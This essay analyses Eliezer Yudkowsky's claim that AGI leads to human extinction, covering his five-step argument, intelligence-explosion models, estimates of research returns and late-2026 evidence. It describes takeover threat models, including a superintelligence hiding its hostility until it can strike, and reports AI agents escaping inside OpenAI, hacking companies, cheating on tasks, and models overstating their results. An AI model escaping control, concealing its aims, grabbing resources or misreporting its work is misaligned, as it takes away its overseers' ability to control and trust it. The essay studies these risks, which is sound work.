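# Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that artificial general intelligence means human extinction: its premises and the strongest counterarguments

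## What does it mean to say that AGI and human extinction are one event?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who argues that artificial intelligence will kill everyone if companies keep developing it as they do now. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

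Yudkowsky claims that artificial general intelligence built with present methods leads so surely and so soon to extinction that the two are in effect one event. Many AI researchers think extinction is possible, but his claim is much stronger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement appears near the top of *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's summary of its case, but someone could sign it while putting the chance of extinction at 5 per cent.

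Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. A superintelligence greatly surpasses humans in every kind of thinking, including science and strategy. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines it as AI that can "substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities", including military ones. An AI is misaligned if its goals seriously conflict with what its developers intended, and alignment is the work of preventing that.

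A takeover happens when misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans without making and keeping a deal with them. Humans might survive a takeover but permanently lose control over their future, which is called disempowerment. Extinction is the death of every human. If an AI killed eight billion of the 8.3 billion people now alive, it would be the worst catastrophe in history but not extinction, because 300 million people would survive.

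### The argument in five steps

The thesis breaks down into five claims, each of which takes the earlier ones for granted.

1. General intelligence soon becomes superintelligence.
2. The superintelligence pursues goals.
3. Its goals are wrong, in that its developers did not intend them.
4. It can defeat humanity.
5. Having won, it leaves no survivors.

The jump in step 1 would come largely from an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI ability driven by AIs improving AI. MIRI uses "goals" in step 2 to mean that the AI persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has feelings. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which defends its pieces, finds a new plan when an opponent spoils the old one, and always plays to win. MIRI expects any AI that can finish long, difficult projects in the real world to have the same persistence,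 because those projects require it.

Yudkowsky expects the goals to be wrong because engineers do not write a modern AI's goals into it. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will aim at. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, identifies this as one of the core sources of danger in their account.

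The middle steps of the argument depend on two older ideas. Orthogonality is the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become kind just because it became more intelligent. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power. If this holds, one can predict a conflict between humans and a superintelligence without knowing its final goal. Yudkowsky took both ideas for granted in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, and told readers who could not see why they were true to find a different introduction.

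MIRI presents the case in nearly the order above, except that it puts winning and killing under one heading, the danger of building superintelligences with wrong goals. But an AI might be able to seize all power and then leave people alive. Several researchers who fear a takeover, among them Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman, deny that a takeover would almost surely kill everyone. They disagree with Yudkowsky mostly about step 5.

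### How two events become one

Each step has a probability that depends on the steps before it. Multiplying the five gives the chance that AGI leads to extinction by this particular route, and so a lower limit on the chance that it does so at all:

P(extinction | AGI) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here p₁ is the probability that AGI soon becomes superintelligence, p₂ the probability that such a superintelligence pursues goals, and so on up to p₅, the probability that an AI that has already taken over leaves nobody alive. AGI and extinction approach being one event as all five numbers approach 1. If each is 0.9, their product is only 0.59, and for the product to reach 0.9, each must be about 0.98. If p₅ is 0.5, the probability of extinction by this route is at most 0.5, however certain the takeover. Even if AGI did guarantee extinction, extinction would not imply AGI, since humanity could die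 out from some other cause without ever building it.

Yudkowsky would object to relying on the product alone, because on his view a failed step may not save anyone. In the 2022 list, he guesses that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. A cautious company that builds only a weak, safe system does nothing to stop them. Unless somebody performs what he calls a "pivotal act", using a powerful AI to prevent everyone else from building a misaligned one, the sequence starts again with the next developer. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) quotes a listener's remark about an interview with Yudkowsky. The interviewer pictured doom as a chain of events in which any broken link lets humanity live, while Yudkowsky thought survival was the outcome that required every link to hold.

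That reply is strongest when the next developer's AI might succeed at something the first one failed to do, such as improving itself quickly or overpowering its opponents. It helps much less with step 5. If AIs that win tend to spare people for reasons that apply to most AIs, a second winner would tend to spare them too. The first winner would also be unlikely to let a rival appear.

For the two events to also coincide in time, little time can pass between AGI and superintelligence, between superintelligence and victory, or between victory and the last death. MIRI expects an AGI that can do science to outperform humans "immediately (or very quickly)". The texts differ widely on how fast the rest happens. The 2022 list describes the most extreme case, in which everybody on Earth falls dead "within the same second" after a hidden attack. In *The Problem*, MIRI writes that fast-growing machine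 industry could make the planet uninhabitable within a few months. In the book's three-chapter story, a fictional AI named Sable starts a plague that, as Kraus notes, goes on for years. Sable becomes a true superintelligence only after releasing the plague.

The thesis requires that nobody gets to learn from the failure and try again, though extinction need not come on the same day as AGI. Developers can correct their mistakes with weak systems, but they get no second attempt after the first misaligned system strong enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try" and thinks practically all of the real danger lies there. People might not even notice when it happens. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively, so it could appear to serve people very well for some time between the fatal mistake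 and the first death.

The claim does not depend on when AGI arrives. Kraus observes that Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time forecasting dates, though they insist that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out that AI will be more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were two decades away.

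### From Good's last invention to the 2025 book

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than Yudkowsky. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

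Later writers have emphasized that proviso, but Good himself was not a pessimist. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) points out that people cite Good's paper for a single paragraph and overlook its first sentence, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early. jefftk reads Good as fearing that humanity would destroy itself without one.

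Yudkowsky started with a similar outlook. By MIRI's own account, he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to think that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to it. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes a wider move in the 2000s from futurist speculation to reasoning with decision theory and Bayesian probability, in which researchers modelled an AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value. Step 2 of the thesis still describes an AI somewhat like that agent.

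In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing the blog posts that led to LessWrong, the online forum where much of this argument has since taken place. The institute took its present name in 2013 and worked for several years on mathematical problems that it thought relevant to alignment. By 2020, MIRI reports, its leaders doubted that their own research or anyone else's would succeed in time. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". *AGI Ruin* followed that year. He called it a "poorly organized list of individual rants" and said he published it because he had failed several times to write a better one. It became the fullest statement of why he expected AGI to be lethal. After the success of ChatGPT in 2023, MIRI put much of its effort into reaching the public. The book came out on 16 September 2025.

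Yudkowsky used the term AGI in his 2022 list, but he and Soares avoid it in the book because of, in a phrase that Kraus quotes, "how much people disagree about what it means". The definition was already a problem in 2023, when MIRI acknowledged that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that spring, might count as AGI on some definitions. MIRI instead specified "STEM-level AGI", meaning an AI with the general ability to reason about the hard sciences.

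The book's central claim is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This is weaker than a claim about AGI because it is conditional on superintelligence, so it depends on steps 2 to 5 but not on step 1. A reader could accept it and still expect decades of ordinary life alongside machines of about human ability. Yudkowsky and his colleagues do not expect that. MIRI writes that human-level generality is "likely to quickly result in artificial superintelligence". Combined with the book's claim, this forecast makes AGI and extinction in effect one event.

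*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's name on LessWrong) appeared exactly a year after the book. It offered a thousand free copies of the e-book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting", an offer MIRI also announced on its own site. The article reports that an Anthropic model, Mythos, has the hacking ability of a nation state. It also reports that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. According to the article, the agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

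These incidents are some evidence for steps 2 and 3, since the agents pursued ends that nobody had assigned to them and grabbed resources, as instrumental convergence predicts. They tell us little about steps 4 and 5. Humanity survived them and could study what had gone wrong, so by Yudkowsky's own criterion these systems came before the first critical try. Kraus had made a related point in 2025, that Yudkowsky and Soares were not worried about any AI that then existed. The fact that people have survived contact with present-day AI therefore does not refute them.

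### What the thesis does not claim

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. He writes in the 2022 list that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turn out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the situation to the history of activation functions, the small formulas that artificial neurons apply to their inputs. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, which is complicated and fragile. The ReLU, which replaced it and worked much better, simply returns the input or zero, whichever is larger. Researchers had the mathematics for it all along but took decades to find it. He expects the first superintelligence to arrive while alignment methods are still complicated and fragile, as the sigmoid was.

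Yudkowsky thinks ordinary human science could solve alignment if it had a century and unlimited retries. MIRI's 2023 essay calls the outlook "extremely dire, but not hopeless", and says that news of AGI being 200 years away would be grounds for outright optimism. The thesis is thus a claim about how fast alignment research advances relative to AI capabilities, and it would no longer hold if alignment research got far enough ahead.

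MIRI's best-known estimate is also conditional. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. That response would start with an "off switch", the monitoring and legal machinery governments would need to shut down frontier projects, followed by a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. The estimate doesn't apply if governments act, but it does include the possibility that nobody manages to build superintelligence even without a ban. MIRI's probability of extinction if somebody does build it must therefore be at least as high, and is presumably higher. Whether anyone could justify such confidence is disputed.

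### The "any survivors" standard

In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky asks only for "a significant chance of there being any survivors" and adds that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He does not ask for provable safety or a machine with exactly human values, though critics have sometimes taken him to be demanding perfection. He sets the standard this low because he thinks nearly all the difficulty is in meeting it. He believes that anyone who could bring the risk down from near certainty to something less could get it under 5 per cent with only slightly more effort.

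This works well as a reply to the charge of perfectionism, but it also makes step 5, the step from misalignment to extinction, true by definition. If alignment counts as solved whenever anybody survives, then it fails only when everybody dies. On the ordinary meaning of misalignment, the step needs a lot of argument. Suppose an AI seized the planet against its makers' wishes but kept a few million people in a reserve. It would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, because its goals would go seriously against what the developers intended, yet under the 2022 standard its makers would have solved alignment. MIRI avoids this confusion in *The Problem* by using "wrong goals" to mean goals that the developers did not intend, and it gives separate reasons why an AI with such goals would wipe people out.

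Yudkowsky also sets a stricter test in the same passage. He writes that he would accept an AGI that carries out some superhuman feat of engineering with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. An AI that left only a few million people alive would have killed more than eight billion, so it would fail this test even though it passes the test of leaving survivors. Most people who worry about a takeover would call it a failure without needing either test.

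## Would general intelligence quickly become far greater than human?

Yudkowsky expects AI to pass through the human range of ability quickly and to keep improving. Much of his thesis depends on that speed, because if machines spent twenty years at about the level of a good scientist, people could study them, debate them and perhaps ban the next model. People in this debate disagree about how soon AI would far surpass humans after reaching their level, but few think that intelligence has a ceiling there.

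Since 2001, Yudkowsky has written about machines that redesign themselves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues think he may have coined the term "recursive self-improvement" (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the question as one about investment. He asks whether, when an AI invests thought in becoming a better thinker, each improvement makes a larger one possible. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Whether the chain reaction grew or died out depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. With k below 1, a chain reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor k reached 1.0006, the output doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The output grew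 that slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had been enough to bring k to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how soon each neutron produces new ones as well as on how many it produces.

Yudkowsky calls the corresponding futures of AI a fizzle, a combustion and an explosion. In the fizzle, each gain in ability requires exponentially more thinking than the last, and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann get little more done than one. In the combustion, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole world economy. In the explosion, one system finds large improvements in its own code, or rents or steals more computers, and uses the gains to improve further without waiting for a new chip factory.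 He leaves open whether the climb to superintelligence would take years or seconds.

His main evidence for the intelligence explosion is the short evolutionary step from apes to humans. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Natural selection found them by blind mutation and recombination, and he sees no sign that each further improvement took ten times as long as the one before. If the problem stayed as hard as it was for evolution, but the mind being improved did the searching itself, he argues that each gain would speed up the search for the next. He infers that a self-improving mind either gets stuck, as all AIs had by 2013, or improves faster and faster, with only a narrow range in between where progress is steady.

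The evidence from evolution is thin. Yudkowsky himself calls his comparison of hominid species "incredibly oversimplified", and nobody knows how to estimate the returns on computer science research from fossil skulls. Human evolution shows that modest changes to a brain can have enormous practical effects, but it is a much poorer guide to how hard it would be for a machine to find the next improvement.

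His argument that AI could become more intelligent than humans is stronger. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. MIRI adds that the birth canal limited the size of the human brain, since a wider canal would have made it hard to walk upright, whereas an AI can be given ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. These are good reasons to doubt that AI would stop at the human level, but we cannot infer from them how long it would take to go far beyond it.

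### Go, and the argument with Robin Hanson

Both Yudkowsky and MIRI cite AlphaGo Zero as a case of AI surpassing humans almost at once. DeepMind presented this Go program in 2017. It started with only the rules and no human games to learn from, and after three days of playing against itself it was stronger than any person. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky stresses that it played better for discarding centuries of human Go knowledge. ("Foom" is his nickname for a sudden intelligence explosion.) Engineers at one laboratory improved and simplified the architecture, without any AI redesigning itself, and in about two years Go programs went from posing no threat to professionals to being far stronger than them. He concluded that AI can quickly surpass people even without self-improvement, and admitted that he had not predicted such speed.

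In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts about whether AI would take off suddenly. They later collected the posts in a book. As Yudkowsky recalls it, Hanson thought that a clever architecture matters little compared with accumulated knowledge and special-purpose parts. In this account, Hanson expected many companies to build those parts and supply one another, so no single laboratory could get far ahead. He explained the human lead over chimpanzees as a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate culture.

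Hanson modelled an economy that can copy human minds as software and put the copies to work. He estimated that it would double in size every month to every year, while the actual world economy was doubling about every fifteen years. Yudkowsky objected that this included only the gain from having more minds and left out the gains from faster, larger and better-designed ones. He argued that no number of chimpanzees can do the work of one human. Hanson answered that he could leave a factor out of a formal model without thinking it negligible. He also argued that AlphaGo Zero, as one capable system built mainly around one simple tool, offered little evidence about how complex a system must be to have strong abilities across many fields.

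The systems that followed fit neither Yudkowsky's nor Hanson's views very well. Large language models use a general architecture with few special-purpose parts, and a handful of companies build the best of them, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But they learned most of what they know from human writing, the accumulated culture that Hanson emphasised and that AlphaGo Zero did without. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has moved back towards AlphaGo Zero's method, with models making many attempts at a problem and learning from the ones that a computer can check (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). How far this method can go depends on how much of the world resembles Go, which has exact rules and a clear winner. Research on AI algorithms partly resembles Go, since a program can run a change and measure the result.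 In biology, feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive.

### Two hundred years a week

MIRI also points to hardware speed: transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. It asks readers to imagine superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, and says they would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week.

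The arithmetic is right for thinking time, since 10,000 weeks is about 192 years. But the factor of 10,000 is an assumption. It does not follow from the transistor figure, because a computer needs a great many switching steps for a single thought. Faster thinking also does not speed up progress by the same factor. MIRI acknowledges this a few lines later, noting that a car that is 100 times faster does not let you shop for groceries 100 times faster. If one per cent of a research project is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up, thinking 10,000 times faster makes the whole project only about 99 times faster, so a week yields just under two years of progress.

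MIRI replies that a fast mind would find ways to wait less. Designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because each real test is slow and expensive, and a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than we do could prepare for every test that way. This is plausible for some kinds of work, and even 99-fold progress would overwhelm most human institutions. But the speed of an intelligence explosion would then depend on how much waiting AI research involves, which we can't work out from how fast chips switch.

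### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Economists have a simple model of the process. Let r be the number of times software ability doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as good does research twice as fast. To double their ability again, the AIs must multiply the cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and the AIs do that work at twice the speed. The time per doubling changes by this factor:

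2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last, so the doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and so on. The total time approaches about 41 months, however many doublings there are. Ability has risen a thousandfold shortly before month 40, and in the model all further growth happens in the few weeks that remain. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the first four take 12, 16, 22 and 29 months. Progress never stops, but the feedback cannot make the doublings come faster. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year.

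The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that arguments for an intelligence explosion rest on poorly supported growth assumptions, and *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists him among the critics who hold this view. Ideas do get harder to find. Chan and colleagues note that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more researchers. AI has also used up some easy gains, such as deleting duplicated text from training data. But the model already includes diminishing returns, which lower r. Even if Thorstad is right that each idea takes more research than the last, an explosion could still happen if the AI workforce grows faster than the amount of research each idea requires. Resolving the disagreement therefore depends on measuring which grows faster.

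*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r and adds a new one. The estimate for computer chess comes from Erdil and colleagues (2024), and those for computer vision and language models come from Ho and Whitfill (2025). The last two columns of the table are calculated with the formula above, again assuming that the first doubling takes 12 months.

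| Source of the data | Central estimate of r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer | never |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter | about 23 years |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter | about 7.5 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter | about 3.6 years |

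Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Even the estimates that allow an explosion differ on how long it would take, from under four years to more than twenty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, discusses the work on chess and other software and calls the evidence inconclusive, but still recommends preparing for explosive growth.

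Chan and colleagues work through a faster case. They average Ho and Whitfill's results and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. After about 17 months, AI software is improving ten times as fast as today, making a present-day year of progress in five weeks. Oddly, their averages imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Most models assume that the rate less than doubles, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Removing this feature while keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23, so the conclusion does not depend much on it.

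It depends far more on r itself, and Chan and colleagues list reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Researchers measured r during years when computing power was also growing fast, so they may have credited software with gains that came from chips, which would make their estimates too high. Most of them also ignored improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the estimates too low.

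Another problem with r is that the standard model assumes enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Yudkowsky makes the same objection with his example of chimpanzees. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the amount of research that AIs get out of a chip on tasks they can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks they can do at all. An explosion needs both to grow fast enough. If only efficiency grows, the tasks that only humans can do limit progress, and if only capability grows, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

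On historical data, capability easily meets its condition, with a return of 3.45 against a threshold of 1, while efficiency barely does, at 1.07. Tadepalli sampled the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the samples. Tadepalli warns that this is not a 49 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs only span the published evidence. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten.

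The philosopher Toby Ord raises a more basic objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He observes that models of this kind usually describe an explosion of efficiency, in which the number of AI workers grows but each is about as clever as before. He treats this as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also work on becoming cleverer. Still, the thesis requires a machine that surpasses humans in every kind of thinking, and a value of r above 1 is not enough by itself to produce one.

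Ord also answers a sceptical argument based on chess programs, whose ratings have risen only linearly while the computers they run on got exponentially faster. The usual chess rating is logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. For most kinds of intelligence, nobody knows which scale is the natural one.

### Chips, experiments and waiting

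The simple model assumes that thought alone improves AI. In practice, researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the model overstates the case if experiments matter a lot and software progress does not greatly reduce the computing power they need.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that whether software alone could drive an explosion depends on how easily extra thinking can replace chips, which economists measure with a number written σ. Such an explosion is possible if σ is above 1, because extra thinking can then make up for missing chips. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits useful research, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion could then happen only if discoveries made further discoveries so much easier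 that a constant number of human researchers could start one without AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and other industries have not found an effect that strong.

Estimates of σ range from almost no substitution to easy substitution. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that much. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success, and better researchers might extrapolate further.

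Yudkowsky would expect an AI to get past obstacles to its own improvement. He notes that an intelligent agent looks for a way around whatever is slowing it down, whereas the uranium in a reactor does not try to push back out the control rod that slows its reaction. He expected large gains from an AI making better use of the computers it already has. It is reasonable to expect an AI to find a way around any one obstacle, but that does not mean the way around will be quick.

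The harder limit may be the time AI takes to get from one system to its improved successor, which Ord considers the crucial quantity. If that time stays fixed, ability can still grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time, as the simple model predicts, however large each improvement is. For that, the time between successors has to shrink towards zero. Chan and colleagues put the longest current training runs at three months or more. Companies can improve a model between such runs, and other parts of the process take seconds, but Ord doubts that the quick parts could produce an explosion on their own. He thinks it quite plausible that growth would speed up as machines replace people, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off.

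None of this would by itself prevent extinction. The thesis requires only that AI get far enough above human intelligence, soon enough, to defeat us, which does not take infinite intelligence or mathematically extraordinary growth. Ord lists several points where growth might stall, from the limits of silicon chips and neural networks to a lack of training data, and some of them might lie far above the human level. The physical limits on what an AI could do with its intelligence bear on a separate question, whether it could overpower humanity.

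### Continuous but fast

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, has argued with Yudkowsky for years about how fast AI will improve. Christiano expects gradual progress. He thinks that before anyone has an AI that transforms the world, many people will have slightly worse ones and will already be using them and investing heavily in them. As a test of this view, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If he is right, surprises will be small and rivals will stay close behind the leader, so a basement project cannot suddenly overtake everybody.

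Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this at length in late 2021. In the published transcript, they discuss EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, straightforwardly refuted Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. Two weeks earlier, he had called another result "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer".

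They also estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave about 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability Christiano did, so the result is weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favour.

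Continuous progress can still be very fast. The philosopher William MacAskill, who is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky, guesses that once AI has fully automated AI research, the world will get three to five years of progress in one year. He calls this the more muted scenario, and puts the chance of a much larger explosion at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems in 2023 could complete research tasks that take an expert seconds, and by 2026 they could complete tasks that take hours to days. MacAskill's guess amounts to a jump of at least that size in a single year, from a much higher starting point. People could see it coming, but governments would still have trouble passing a law in time.

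A step-by-step rise in intelligence would refute Yudkowsky only if the steps were also slow. It would still count against his most dramatic scenario, in which a single AI far surpasses everyone else before anyone knows what is happening.

### The record in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's earlier figures, which Tadepalli uses, the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 on. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 110 days. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

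An intelligence explosion would shorten the doubling time in its early stages, but so would a large increase in spending. Tadepalli cites an estimate that software accounts for only 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons and extra computing power for the rest, and buying more chips is not self-improvement. Ord cautions that even an AI with an infinite time horizon, meaning one that never fails at the kind of computer task METR sets, might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having new ideas.

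Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, also shows rapid and fairly continuous progress. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 11 November, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the old record and ahead of the trend. Within a week, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. Progress has therefore sped up, as Yudkowsky would expect, while the two rivals remain close, as Christiano would expect.

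AI's growing role in AI research is more telling evidence. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimated that by August AI was completing 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in the spring. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents finished 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October without help, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

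These numbers are remarkable, but the work that still needs humans limits how much faster research can go. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times faster. At 90 per cent it would go ten times faster, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come when AI took over the last tasks that need a human. Until then, the record of progress would look much the same whether or not an intelligence explosion was coming.

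Those last tasks may be the difficult ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which two models were asked to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Neither model had seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are not fairly comparable.

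Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself. On their rough figures, each one-point rise on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent. They conclude that the acceleration is not self-sustaining yet, though the gain per point seems to be growing. They also point out that I. J. Good's 1965 argument has a gap, because even full automation of AI research need not cause an explosion if diminishing returns or bottlenecks are strong enough.

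Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept most of this record but still expect slower change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they predict that AI will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, a description that fits Epoch's experiment well. This chasm is a stronger reply to Yudkowsky than slow adoption. A hospital or a ministry may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but an AI company can use a new model for research the day it is ready, and a hostile superintelligence would not wait for anyone to adopt it. If AI stays weak at open-ended research, however, it can't take over the work of improving itself.

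The evidence makes a rapid move from AGI to superintelligence a serious possibility. But it doesn't support a probability anywhere near the 98 per cent that each step would need for the whole argument to be 90 per cent likely to hold.

### Has AGI already arrived?

A leading AI company estimates that AI systems now do a quarter of its research, and humanity has not gone extinct. On the face of it, this is a difficulty for the view that the arrival of AGI and human extinction are a single event.

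Yudkowsky can answer that these systems are not AGI. Chan and colleagues report that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat, misrepresent their work and fail at some tasks. GPT-6 could not solve some of the debugging problems that OpenAI's experienced researchers solve in hours or days. Given that record, one can fairly say that AGI isn't here. Yudkowsky's confident forecast also doesn't cover borderline cases. He expects an intelligence explosion from minds well above von Neumann's level, and says he is less sure the further below that level a mind is. If this answer is right, step 1 remains a prediction that nobody has yet been able to test.

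Others will say that AGI has already arrived. If GPT-4 counted, as MIRI allowed it might, more than three years have passed without a superintelligence, and MIRI was wrong to expect one to follow quickly. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, Clara Collier recalls Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. It has spent years there. MIRI has a partial defence, since it expects weak AIs to be subhuman at some skills and superhuman at others, and never to match humans evenly across them. But if AI develops that way, it is hard to see how the arrival of AGI could coincide with anything else, because it would have no date.

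So either AGI has not arrived, or the claim has to be about superintelligence. The book makes the claim about superintelligence, and its defenders accept that. *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes Collier's charge that the book needs a fast takeoff and barely argues for one. Its author thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely but not essential to the danger, and notes that Yudkowsky and Soares delayed the rise of Sable, the AI in their story, to make that point. This defends the book's claim but gives up the stronger claim that AGI itself means extinction, since a decade could then pass between AGI and superintelligence.

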